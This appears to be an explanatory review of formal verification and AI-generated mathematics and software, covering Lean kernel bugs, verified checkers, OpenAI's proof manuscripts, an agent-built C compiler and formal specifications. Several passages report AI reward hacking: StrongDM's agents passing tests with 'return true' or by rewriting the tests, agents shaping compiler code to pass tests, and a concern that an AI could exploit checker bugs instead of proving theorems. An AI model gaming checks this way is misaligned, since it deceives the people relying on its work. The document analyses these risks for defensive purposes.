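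*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by the creator of Lean, explains what went wrong. When a user defines certain complicated types of object, the kernel builds a simpler auxiliary type and checks that instead. Some of the user's expressions could disappear in this step, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could put a nonsensical expression there and derive a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Lean's outer layer would normally have caught the nonsensical expression, but the disproof sent the definition straight to the kernel. The developers posted a fix within an hour of the bug report.

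Nanoda did check the part that Lean skipped, but the version used was outdated and had an unrelated bug that let the invalid disproof through. Nanoda's developers had fixed that bug a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. De Moura concludes that independent checkers still work if people keep them up to date, since the disproof needed two different bugs to pass both.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, is less impressed by independent checkers. Writing just after the incident, he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof system's own kernel. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere and finding, when the first one breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Two days later, de Moura reported several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, which a researcher at OpenAI had found with an AI model specialised in security. Nanoda caught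 all of them. These are close to the kind of case Paulson had not seen, although they came from a deliberate search and not from a published false theorem.

Independent checkers also protect better against accidents than against an opponent. Two unrelated bugs will rarely affect the same proof if it was written in good faith, but someone who knows about both bugs can build a proof that triggers both. And checkers are not always independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the same bug as Lean's kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

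Lean's developers responded by proving properties of the checkers themselves. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as a true statement about sets, assuming that set theory is consistent. An assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency.

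Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. This is partly circular, because a faulty kernel could have approved a bad proof about con-leche. But that mistake would let a false Riemann proof through only if con-leche also had a fault and the Riemann proof exploited it. The software that turns con-leche's code into a running program could also have a bug. To reduce that risk, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking procedure.

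The certificate for the Riemann proof lists con-leche, con-ron, Lean's official kernel and several third-party checkers. The versions of con-leche and con-ron bundled with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche, which accepted the proof in just over three minutes.

The communities' statement of November 21 says that Lean's own kernel had checked the exported proof. Maier reports that the next morning the kernel was still checking the full export, though it had already accepted each of the 175,187 files individually. Comparator had also not finished checking the main proof, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for it. The certificate may have been issued slightly before the checks finished, but no checker had rejected the proof.

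A shorter proof soon made this matter less. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version, rewritten with Claude, that cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. Comparator confirmed its statements the next day, and all six kernels in Rubinstein's test accepted it after five hours. The theorems are worded identically in both proofs, but the proofs use different versions of Mathlib, and Sutherland notes that nobody has formally checked that the underlying definitions are equivalent.

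An AI system might find it easier to exploit a bug in the proof checker than to prove a theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this in Lean unless explicitly asked. He still thought verified checkers were necessary, because AI models had become so good at finding bugs. The Riemann proof could now be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed fault that the same proof happened to trigger.

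### The generalised hypothesis

Alpöge's release contains four more theorems. One restates the Riemann hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of ζ that help mathematicians count the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37. The communities' certificate covers only the original hypothesis. Con-leche and Comparator confirmed that the code proves the wider statements as written, but the wording of those statements came with the release, so no one had vetted it beforehand.

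The first of these statements is that no Dirichlet L-function has a zero with a real part greater than ½, excluding the point 1 for functions that have no proper value there. The next is that every zero with a real part strictly between 0 and 1 has a real part of exactly ½. The last is the same claim limited to "primitive" functions, the basic ones from which the others derive, so it follows from the previous statement.

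Artificial Wasteland shows with proofs in Lean that the last two statements would be false if they said "at least 0" instead of "more than 0", because some of these functions have a whole column of zeros whose real part is exactly 0. Rubinstein published his own explanation of why the statements mean what number theorists intend.

That is less scrutiny than Mathlib's statement has received over the years. But the new wording is only a few lines long and uses L-functions that Mathlib had already defined, so careful readers were unlikely to miss a mistake. The claim is also narrower than its name may suggest. Maier notes that mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" for larger families of functions, which these theorems do not cover.

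### Whether the theorem answers the question

Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis is, but they had more than one question in mind when they discussed the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed at some point. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. The theorem is about a fluid under an applied force, as if something were stirring it.

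The force gives mathematicians the freedom to design a push that drives the flow towards a breakdown. Many people would rather know whether a fluid can break down when nothing pushes it. But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, allows a proof of breakdown to use a smooth force in its official description. By that description, OpenAI's theorem answers the question. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a blog post from the following day, treated the theorem as a solution to the prize problem. Hales lists it more exactly as a "forced blowup".

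A breakdown without force would be a stronger result, since it would also answer the prize question with the force set to zero. On November 20, the day of the Riemann release, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes it as stronger than OpenAI's. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote the same day about a proof of breakdown without force. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he found it readable but still incomplete. Lean's kernel can accept either kind of theorem, and only someone who knows why people asked the question can say which one they wanted.

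OpenAI's result raised another matching problem, between the written proof and the Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that the Lean proof does not follow the argument in OpenAI's paper. An AI system translating a proof into code that Lean will accept can change the argument, and might even replace a faulty step with a sound one. The Lean check would then support the theorem but would not reveal the faulty step in the paper.

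Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in every mathematical text, even with a perfect solver for Turing's halting problem. Like Rice's theorem, this result applies to methods that must work in all cases. A specialist can still read one short statement and decide what it means, which is all the Riemann check required. Comparing two long proofs step by step is much harder. Mathematicians who only need OpenAI's theorem can rely on the Lean version, but anyone who wants to borrow a step from the paper still has to check that step themselves.

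## What is lost when a correct result is not understood?

People have to understand a proof to borrow a step from it, extend it or teach it, and a computer check helps little with that. A proof is correct if its theorem follows from the axioms. A person understands it if they can explain why it works, say where it uses each condition, and judge what would happen if a condition were removed. Mathematicians used to gain some understanding of a proof whenever they checked it, because they had to work through the argument. In October 2026, OpenAI released more new proofs in one day than anyone could work through in a year.

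### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups (TechSpot, *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*, 2026). Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). They took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*).

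*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) describes full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. But OpenAI was counting families of related results, so 372 is not the number of problems it fully solved. If each family at least partly answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

OpenAI warned that results without a formal version might contain errors, according to *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026). DeMillo and Lipton count 162 papers checked in Lean. A mathematician who spent one working day on each manuscript would need almost three years to read all 722.

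Some readers complained that the proofs gave no insight. DeMillo and Lipton call them dense and unreadable, but discuss no particular manuscript. They also cite Terence Tao's warning that undigested machine solutions "contaminate" mathematics, because people stop looking for more illuminating ones.

### Proof as a social process

The computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton have argued about this for nearly fifty years. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, an attack on proving programs correct. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, criticise it, simplify it and use it in their own work. People are unlikely to do this for a long, tedious proof about a program.

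Their new paper applies the argument to AI. Generating a proof now takes almost no effort, while human attention is as scarce as ever. They object to relying on machine-checked proofs for three reasons, which they call specification, regress and utility.

The specification objection is that a computer may check a flawless proof of the wrong statement. DeMillo and Lipton's example is Euler's formula of 1750, which says that the number of corners of a flat-sided solid, minus the number of edges, plus the number of faces, is always 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But for a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside, it is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4, and for a square picture frame the result is 0. Euler was thinking of solids without holes or hollows, but mathematicians needed another century to define such solids properly.

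This is a serious problem when people collect proofs in bulk. Number 10's *SP-03* (2026), a post on DeMillo's blog, describes Left to Solve, a website that invites visitors to use their AI agents to work on 45,232 open problems. Press reports in December credited the site with 2,616 solutions, but reviewers had already judged that many of the proofs accepted by machine answered the wrong question.

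Not understanding a correct result is much less of a problem when specialists have vetted a short statement of it in advance. DeMillo and Lipton predict that, for truly interesting theorems, people will keep having to revise the definitions and formal provers will never give a clean verdict. Their preprint is dated November 18, three days before the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the Riemann hypothesis.

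Regress is the problem that whatever checks a result must itself be checked. DeMillo and Lipton say that a mathematician who accepts a Lean proof must trust the AI model's reasoning, its translation into Lean, the compiler and the kernel. They cite Ken Thompson, who showed in 1984 that a doctored compiler can insert a flaw into a program whose source code looks clean.

But nobody has to trust the model's reasoning to accept the theorem. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that a working kernel rejects an incorrect proof whoever proposed it. Independent checkers reduce the remaining risk that the kernel has a bug. DeMillo and Lipton reply that both Lean's kernel and the independent checker nanoda accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, and they blame shared blind spots. De Moura's postmortem contradicts that explanation, since the two bugs were unrelated.

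DeMillo and Lipton also fear that one false theorem in a shared library would let people prove anything, undermining every later result. A kernel bug could let such a theorem in, but people can recheck the stored proofs after developers fix the bug. DeMillo and Lipton also cite several manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised because of errors. They don't say whether Lean had checked any of them, so these cases may show only that unchecked papers contain mistakes.

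### What a bare "yes" is worth

In the utility objection, DeMillo and Lipton assume that the specification is right and the check is flawless, and then ask, "So what?" Lean only returns a yes or no, while a readable proof can teach a technique that works on other problems. They conclude that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn anything from it.

People can use a theorem without understanding its proof. In 1976, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but he could guarantee its answers only if the generalised Riemann hypothesis was true. The new proof covers the functions that the test depends on, so the guarantee now holds even if nobody understands the proof.

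A bare "yes" is useful only to someone who has asked the right question. Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that people can't work out what they need to know if they lack a crucial part of the understanding. Suppose an engineer asks whether the vibrations in a bridge eventually die out. The correct answer may be "yes" even if the bridge would break first. A proof that the engineer could follow would show what controls how fast the vibrations fade, and might prompt the engineer to ask whether they fade before the bridge breaks.

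DeMillo and Lipton suggest that an AI company test for understanding by picking one theorem and sending someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to explain the proof, defend its definitions and answer questions. A correct proof could fail this test, as the Riemann proof might have when Alpöge released it, because he had not yet mastered it.

### Compression debt

Part of what makes a proof useful to others can be measured. Mathematicians usually split a long proof into lemmas, smaller named results that later proofs can cite. Compression debt measures how much of a proof its author has written out in full instead of splitting into lemmas.

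For example, we can prove that *n*³ − *n* is a multiple of 6 for every whole number *n* by checking the six possible remainders when *n* is divided by 6. For the remainders 0 to 5, the formula gives 0, 0, 6, 24, 60 and 120, all multiples of 6. This proof is correct, but little of it is useful elsewhere.

Another proof begins with the lemma that one of any *m* consecutive whole numbers is a multiple of *m*. The expression *n*³ − *n* equals (*n* − 1) × *n* × (*n* + 1), which is the product of three consecutive whole numbers. By the lemma, at least one of them is even and one is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 6.

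Now suppose someone wants to show that the product of four consecutive numbers is a multiple of 24. The lemma guarantees that one of the numbers is a multiple of 3 and one is a multiple of 4. Besides the multiple of 4, another of the numbers must be even. Someone using the method of remainders would have to start again and check 24 cases.

Barlark's *AI Writes Math Proofs Twenty Times Longer Than Humans Do* (2026), an article on an AI-written news site, summarises a December 2026 study of this measure. The researchers compared 192 main theorems by OpenAI's agents with the main theorems of 51 human-led projects and with Mathlib's 156,127 theorems. For statements of similar length, the agents' proofs were about 20 times as long as human ones, and they had far more compression debt.

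Both people and agents were less likely to build on theorems with high compression debt. Among theorems of the same length, the ones agents built on had as little debt as the ones people built on. So agents benefit from well-organised work much as people do, but they contribute little of it themselves.

Some of the difference may come from the choice of theorems. A short statement can have a very hard proof, as Fermat's Last Theorem does, so matching theorems by the length of their statements does not control for the difficulty of their proofs. Authors may also avoid a theorem because it is a specialised end result, not because its proof is badly organised.

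A separate measurement supports this. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) estimates how much shorter each proof could be if its author proved every repeated passage once and then cited it. Mathlib's authors had achieved 73% of the possible reduction in length. The figure was 61% for human research projects, and for OpenAI's 25,927 proofs it was lower than Mathlib's.

Longer proofs may simply be harder to organise, but Mathlib also did better among proofs of similar size, except for very short ones. However, the measure detects only repetition, so it does not count the benefit of a lemma that appears once in a proof and makes the argument clearer.

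### Tidying up afterwards

Tidying the proofs later may not be enough to fix these problems. According to Barlark, the compression-debt study found that several years of review and maintenance shortened human proofs by only a few percent. A proof 20 times as long as its human equivalent would have to lose 95% of its length to match it.

Proofs of famous results can improve much faster. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every method of solving a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Lance Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. A team at Anthropic, working with Claude, cut the Riemann proof by more than 99% in five days. But experts rushed to study these results because they were important, and most of OpenAI's 372 families will not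 get the same attention.

AI can also do the tidying cheaply. *Par for the Proof* (2026), by researchers at the company Emergence AI, describes an agent that repeatedly rewrites a Lean proof, has the compiler check each version, and keeps any that scores better. It shortened a set of benchmark proofs by an average of 80.5%, for $2.83 each. If it did as well on a proof 20 times as long as the human version, the result would still be about four times as long as the human version. The researchers suspect that shortening proofs further requires building them differently from the start.

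*Lean Pool* (2026) describes an AI-maintained archive of Lean proofs whose accepted changes include shorter proofs and reusable interfaces. The interfaces address the reuse problem more directly, because a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer. In *UnderPar* (Chen, 2026), a system for the same benchmark, a search that tried standard text edits without an AI model raised the average score from 33.2 to 39.8. Such edits can shorten a proof without making the argument easier to follow.

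Readers can instead ask an AI model to explain the proof. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, says he often asks models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. When a model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find fault with it and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't treat the models' agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. An explanation may also differ from the formal proof, which is all the kernel checks. Bastounis and colleagues say OpenAI's paper on fluid flow differs from its formal proof.

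Even a good explanation takes time to absorb. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates that AI has made them about 50% more productive at mathematics, although it often does in minutes what used to take them hours. They expect people to get much faster, but think that the need to understand the work will always limit their speed to some degree.

### Successors and credit

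An unreadable proof can also discourage people from writing a readable one. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) gives an example from before AI. After leaving academia to found a company, Bessis announced his best theorem in a remark on the final slide of his last invited conference talk, and he never wrote down a proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would do it, but now thinks he removed their incentive by claiming the result.

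Mathematicians sometimes look for new proofs of theorems that have already been proved. DeMillo and Lipton note that mathematicians greatly admired Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg's elementary proof of the prime number theorem, which came half a century after the first proof. If journals, prize committees and employers rewarded such proofs more often, a machine's proof might encourage people to look for a better one.

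Students learn mathematics partly by working through problems and proofs. Arpan Sadhukhan, in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), fears that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, compares the trained ability to check and challenge mathematics to infrastructure that takes generations to build. If universities stop training people with this ability, they can't quickly train more when a specification needs checking.

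None of this is a reason to keep AI away from open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand and explore the subject, but not protect unsolved problems to preserve a familiar way of working. He wants public knowledge and understanding to grow, whether people or AI make the discoveries.

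Readers who don't understand a proof may also miss whose ideas it uses. On October 26, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. But the committee members, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, complained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that the proof did not properly credit the earlier human work it rests on.

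Lean can list every formal theorem that a proof depends on, but it can't identify which paper an idea came from. If a citation is missing, only someone who knows the field is likely to notice. Mathematicians depend on credit for jobs and funding, and a missing citation also makes it harder for readers to find the paper that first explained the idea.

### Proofs and programs

In *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, Letovsky (2026) suggests that mathematicians could learn from research on how people understand software. For his doctoral thesis in the 1980s, he designed a system that searched a program for familiar patterns and replaced each one with a call to a named routine. He hoped the shorter program would be easier to understand. A mathematician does something similar by citing a known lemma instead of proving it again.

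Letovsky therefore proposes judging how easy a proof is to understand partly by its size, given a shared library of definitions and theorems. An author can shorten a proof by using what the library already contains, or by naming a pattern that the proof repeats. He accepts that other criteria may matter too, but thinks many qualities people admire in a proof, such as elegance and simplicity, tend to make it shorter.

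Suppose an AI agent writes a billing program that calculates sales tax separately in twelve places, and the program passes every test. When the tax rate changes, someone has to find and change all twelve. If the agent had written one routine and used it throughout, they would have to change only one line, and a reviewer would have to check the tax rule only once.

Poor organisation can do more harm in software than in mathematics. A theorem stays true even if nobody edits its proof again, but a billing program has to change when tax law changes. If someone leaves a gap while editing a Lean proof, the kernel will reject the proof. If a billing program calculates tax in twelve places and someone updates only eleven, the program may keep running and charge some customers the wrong amount.

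## Can people trust large software that nobody has read?

People who rely on a large program without reading its code need other evidence that it works. Two projects made public in February 2026 depended almost entirely on such evidence. In one, AI agents wrote a large compiler with little supervision. In the other, a security company told its staff not to review code.

### A compiler written in two weeks

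A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run. If the translation is wrong, a correct program can silently give wrong answers. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 copies of Anthropic's Claude, working in parallel for two weeks, wrote a 100,000-line compiler for C. The work cost just under $20,000.

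Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who ran the project, put most of his effort into the tests, because agents given a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. He gathered existing collections of compiler tests, and the finished compiler passed 99% of the tests in most of them. Late in the project, the agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to block changes that damaged working code.

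The kernel of the Linux operating system was harder to compile because its thousands of files all have to work together, and the 16 agents kept running into the same bug. Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler that people have developed since 1987. His test compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel ran, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had compiled. If it failed, the test recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault, so each agent could work on a different file.

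The compiler eventually built a working Linux for three kinds of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. Carlini also listed its limits. The compiler needed GCC for a small part of the start-up code on ordinary PC processors. Its own assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisation switched off.

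### What outsiders found

Within hours of the release, a user reported that the compiler could not compile "hello world", the one-line program that beginners write first. figitaki (2026) explains in *Fix #1* that the compiler looked for certain standard files only where GCC versions 10 to 14 put them, but recent Linux systems came with version 15. Tests that always run on the same kind of machine can't reveal such a mistake.

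*CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports that SQLite gave correct results when compiled with either GCC or Claude's compiler. The version GCC compiled without optimisation finished the test in about 10 seconds, while the version from Claude's compiler took over two hours, nearly all of it on a single query. The tester also used Claude's compiler on a Linux kernel. It compiled all 2,844 C files without an error, but the linker then reported about 40,000 errors and produced no kernel. Carlini's demonstration had used GCC's assembler and linker, which may explain the different result.

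Regehr (2026) tested the compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. In earlier tests, the compiler had mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Whenever YARPGen found a failure, he cut the program down to a few lines and asked OpenAI's Codex to fix the compiler. One of these programs did little more than divide 3,357,492,005 by 3. After 11 fixes, he ran about 200,000 programs from each tool overnight without finding a mistranslation.

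Eleven fixes were enough for the part of C that Regehr's tools cover, although Lattner (2026) had expected the compiler to generalise poorly to unfamiliar programs. In *The Claude C Compiler*, he judged that the agents had designed parts of it to pass tests. Chris Lattner created LLVM and Clang, which many programmers use to compile C. Regehr still called the bugs basic, the kind people make when they haven't read the C standard closely, and he was sure there were more that his tools could not find. He did not know whether Codex's fixes were good beyond seeming to work, and he did not want to study the code to find out.

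AI agents have since written the missing tools too. *TinyMonOS* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a small operating system along with its assembler, compiler and linker. The three tools can rebuild byte-identical copies of themselves from source code. Of the 113 defects in the product, 91 were in these tools. Rebuilding is a demanding test, but a compiler that mistranslates an operation its own code never uses would still pass.

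### What passing tests can show

If a program passes a run of tests without a failure, we can estimate an upper limit on its failure rate. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*, by the sampling formula from the first section. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 random tests without a failure, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For Regehr's 200,000 clean tests, the limit is about 1 in 67,000.

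The limit applies only to inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose a shop tests its checkout on 3,000 random domestic orders and all succeed. If a tenth of its real orders come from abroad and all of those fail, the true failure rate is 10%, a hundred times the apparent limit of 0.1%. Carlini's 99% pass rate supports no such limit, because those tests were not a random sample of the programs people compile.

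Random test generators have similar gaps. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) note that after Csmith had almost stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, researchers using other methods found many more. Csmith was finding so few because the programs it generates never exercise some parts of a compiler. An overnight run that finds no bugs may therefore be a reason to switch to a different generator.

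Even a valid limit on the failure rate may be too weak. A payment system that handles a million payments a day could fail 1,000 times a day and still meet a limit of 1 in 1,000. To support a limit of one in a billion, its testers would need three billion tests in a row without a failure. Strictly, they would also have to start counting again whenever someone changed the code.

### When an existing program supplies the answers

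Large numbers of tests are useful only with an oracle, which is a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Csmith uses a second compiler as its oracle and looks for programs that behave differently when compiled by each of the two. YARPGen computes what each of its programs should print.

Hobbyists who rebuild the source code of an old video game have an even better oracle, the game itself. If their code compiles to the same bytes as the original, both will behave the same way on every input, because the processor receives the same instructions. The hobbyists don't have to test a sample of inputs or understand the code. Claude's compiler can't be checked against GCC this way, because two correct compilers can translate the same program into different instructions.

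Rebuilt software that perfectly matches the original also has the original's bugs, and its source code may still be hard to read. Most new software has no original to match, so someone has to build up a set of correct answers to check it against.

*Software 2.0* describes a project whose owner lets AI agents write the code unattended and rarely reads it. The program breaks computer commands into their parts, so that another program can decide whether an AI assistant may run them without asking a person. The owner is willing to work this way because the program has a narrow job, it can run through thousands of sample commands in under a minute, and any failures found in use become new tests. He still thinks people should read most AI-written code, because few projects are like this one. An ordinary application handles personal data and passwords and connects to other systems, which makes it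 hard to check thoroughly.

### A company that banned code review

StrongDM's AI team forbids people to write or review code, according to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026). StrongDM says that people instead define what the software should do, which situations it must handle and what constraints apply. Agents then write the code and revise it until it passes the checks.

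Ordinary tests did not work well enough because an agent could pass a narrow test by writing "return true", which gives the same answer to everything, or by rewriting the test to suit the code. The team therefore wrote "scenarios", each describing a complete task that a user wants to carry out, and often stored them separately from the code. An AI model judges how the software handles each scenario. The team then estimates the share of all runs that would satisfy the user, which it calls "satisfaction".

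The software manages people's access to other companies' services, so the team also built imitations of six of those services, including Slack and the login service Okta. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, explains that coding agents built the imitations from the services' public documentation. The team aimed to make them fully compatible with the code libraries customers use to connect to the real services. The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour against the imitations and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system.

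Agents can't easily cheat on scenarios they have never seen, but the imitation services may differ from the real ones in the cases that matter. If a real service takes a minute to cancel a dismissed employee's access, while the imitation does so at once, no scenario would show what the software allows during that minute.

Satisfaction is also an average over the chosen scenarios, and an attacker would look for the rare one that fails. McCarthy doesn't report any satisfaction scores or say how many faults reached customers, so outsiders can't compare the results with those of reviewed software. The method may also be too expensive for many teams. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day per engineer on AI, which Willison puts at about $20,000 a month.

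Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that the ban on review reverses the usual way of assigning responsibility for software, and that regulation is not ready for it. At his company, Modular, Lattner still expects engineers to understand AI-written code and take responsibility for it as fully as if they had written it by hand.

### Proving a program correct

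In formal verification, someone proves that a program (the implementation) meets its specification on every allowed input, and a computer checks the proof. The specification is written in a formal language and usually has preconditions, which define the inputs the program may receive, and postconditions, which define what must be true of its output.

Take a routine that sorts numbers. A first attempt at its specification might require only that no number in the output be larger than the next one. As with the payments program in the first section, a routine that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The proof is one line long, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. Here is what happens to the input 3, 1, 3 as the specification improves:

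| Specification of the output | Wrong output that it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | an empty list |
| In order, same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same length, same set of values | 1, 1, 3 |
| In order, each value as often as in the input | none |

Only the last version requires the routine to return 1, 3, 3. A routine can meet it by starting with an empty list and inserting the input numbers one at a time, each just before the first larger number. The empty list is in order, and each insertion keeps the list in order and adds exactly one copy of the new number. Repeating this argument for every insertion proves that the routine works for lists of any length, which no number of tests could do.

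Even the last specification sets no limit on running time. A routine that tried every possible order until it found the right one would also meet it, but might need 2.4 × 10^18 attempts to sort 20 numbers.

Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean, suggests a shortcut for writing specifications in his essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). People can write a slow program that is obviously correct, and AI can write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same results. He also describes how a security program could take slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, which would let an attacker work out the key by timing it. Tests can easily miss this fault because the program's answers are all correct, but a proof that its timing never depends on the key would rule it out.

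### AI makes proofs cheaper

For decades, few programmers used formal verification because the proofs took so much work. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) gives figures for seL4, an operating-system kernel that people verified by hand. The proofs took about ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel, and ran to more than 20 lines for each line of code.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI models could write a program and its proof from a formal specification. In Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, 82% of tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested, compared with 44% in Verus, a tool for the language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Most solutions were under 100 lines long. On an older set of tasks, where the model is given the program and writes only the proof, the best single model's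 success rate had risen from 68% to 89% in just over a year. The models in these tests are now more than a year old.

In 2026, AI agents began writing and verifying whole programs. Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, used Claude to write and verify lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression software zlib. This took about 660 sessions over two months, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). In July, ImperialViolet found that several AI models could prove detailed properties of part of a decompression program in about 20 minutes, using a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. But the models had to rewrite some of the code to make the proofs easier, and they could not extend a related experiment beyond tiny functions.

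*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a much larger project, in which many Claude Code agents work on verifying xv6, a small operating system. The proofs fill 1.6 million lines of Rocq, a proof language similar to Lean. Each routine in xv6 has its own specification, which the researchers do not fully trust. If the agents write two specifications that conflict, Rocq rejects the proof of the main theorem about the whole system. As with the Riemann proof, people can therefore concentrate on reading the main theorem's statement.

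### Specifications that ask for too little

When AI also writes the specification, it may write one that is easy to satisfy. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a routine that swaps capital and small letters. For a small letter, the AI-written specification required only that the output be a capital letter, so turning "a" into "Q" would have been acceptable. For any other input, it allowed any output. The verifier found no errors, and it also accepted a specification with no requirements.

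The researchers measured this weakness by making 33 altered versions of the routine and running the verifier on each. It rejected 36% of them under the AI's specification and 94% under an exact one. The rejection rate can be used to rank specifications, but it doesn't show an author what to fix.

An AI model can also copy a bug into the specification. Suppose a shop wants to discount orders of $100 or more, but its program discounts only orders above $100. A model that reads both the rule and the program may write "above $100" in the specification, and the verifier will then approve the faulty program. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested this with faulty programs. Models wrote a valid specification that matched the written requirement for only about a quarter of them. In the less common cases where the verifier approved a faulty program,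 the specification more often followed the faulty code than was simply too weak to rule out the bug.

People make similar mistakes. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successful results, about 9% had specifications that were too weak, including some written by people. Another 15% had specifications that AI had translated poorly from another language.

Ordinary tests can help find gaps in a specification. When Dafny checks code that calls a sorting routine, it relies only on the routine's specification, so someone can test that specification by asking Dafny to prove that sorting 3, 1, 3 gives 1, 3, 3. If the specification requires only that the output be in order, Dafny can't prove this, and the author learns that something is missing. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used this method on 110 programs and found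 weak or missing postconditions in programs that the verifier had already accepted. Somebody still has to supply correct examples.

### Faults outside the proof

Under the main theorem about lean-zip, compressing data and then decompressing the result gives back the original. The theorem originally covered every input under one gigabyte, and slides that Lean (2026) published in June contain a later version without that limit. The theorem would also hold for two programs that simply returned their input unchanged, but the developers could rule this out because lean-zip had also passed zlib's existing tests.

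*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip. The researcher removed the proofs, so that Claude would not know the code was verified, and had it attack the program with 105 million generated inputs. Claude found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code. But a 156-byte file whose contents were falsely listed as several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The fault was in the code that opens archive files, and nobody had verified that code.

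Claude also found a memory fault in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program relies on. The proofs assume that the runtime works correctly. They also depend on the checker. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that a bug in Lean could make a bogus short proof appear valid.

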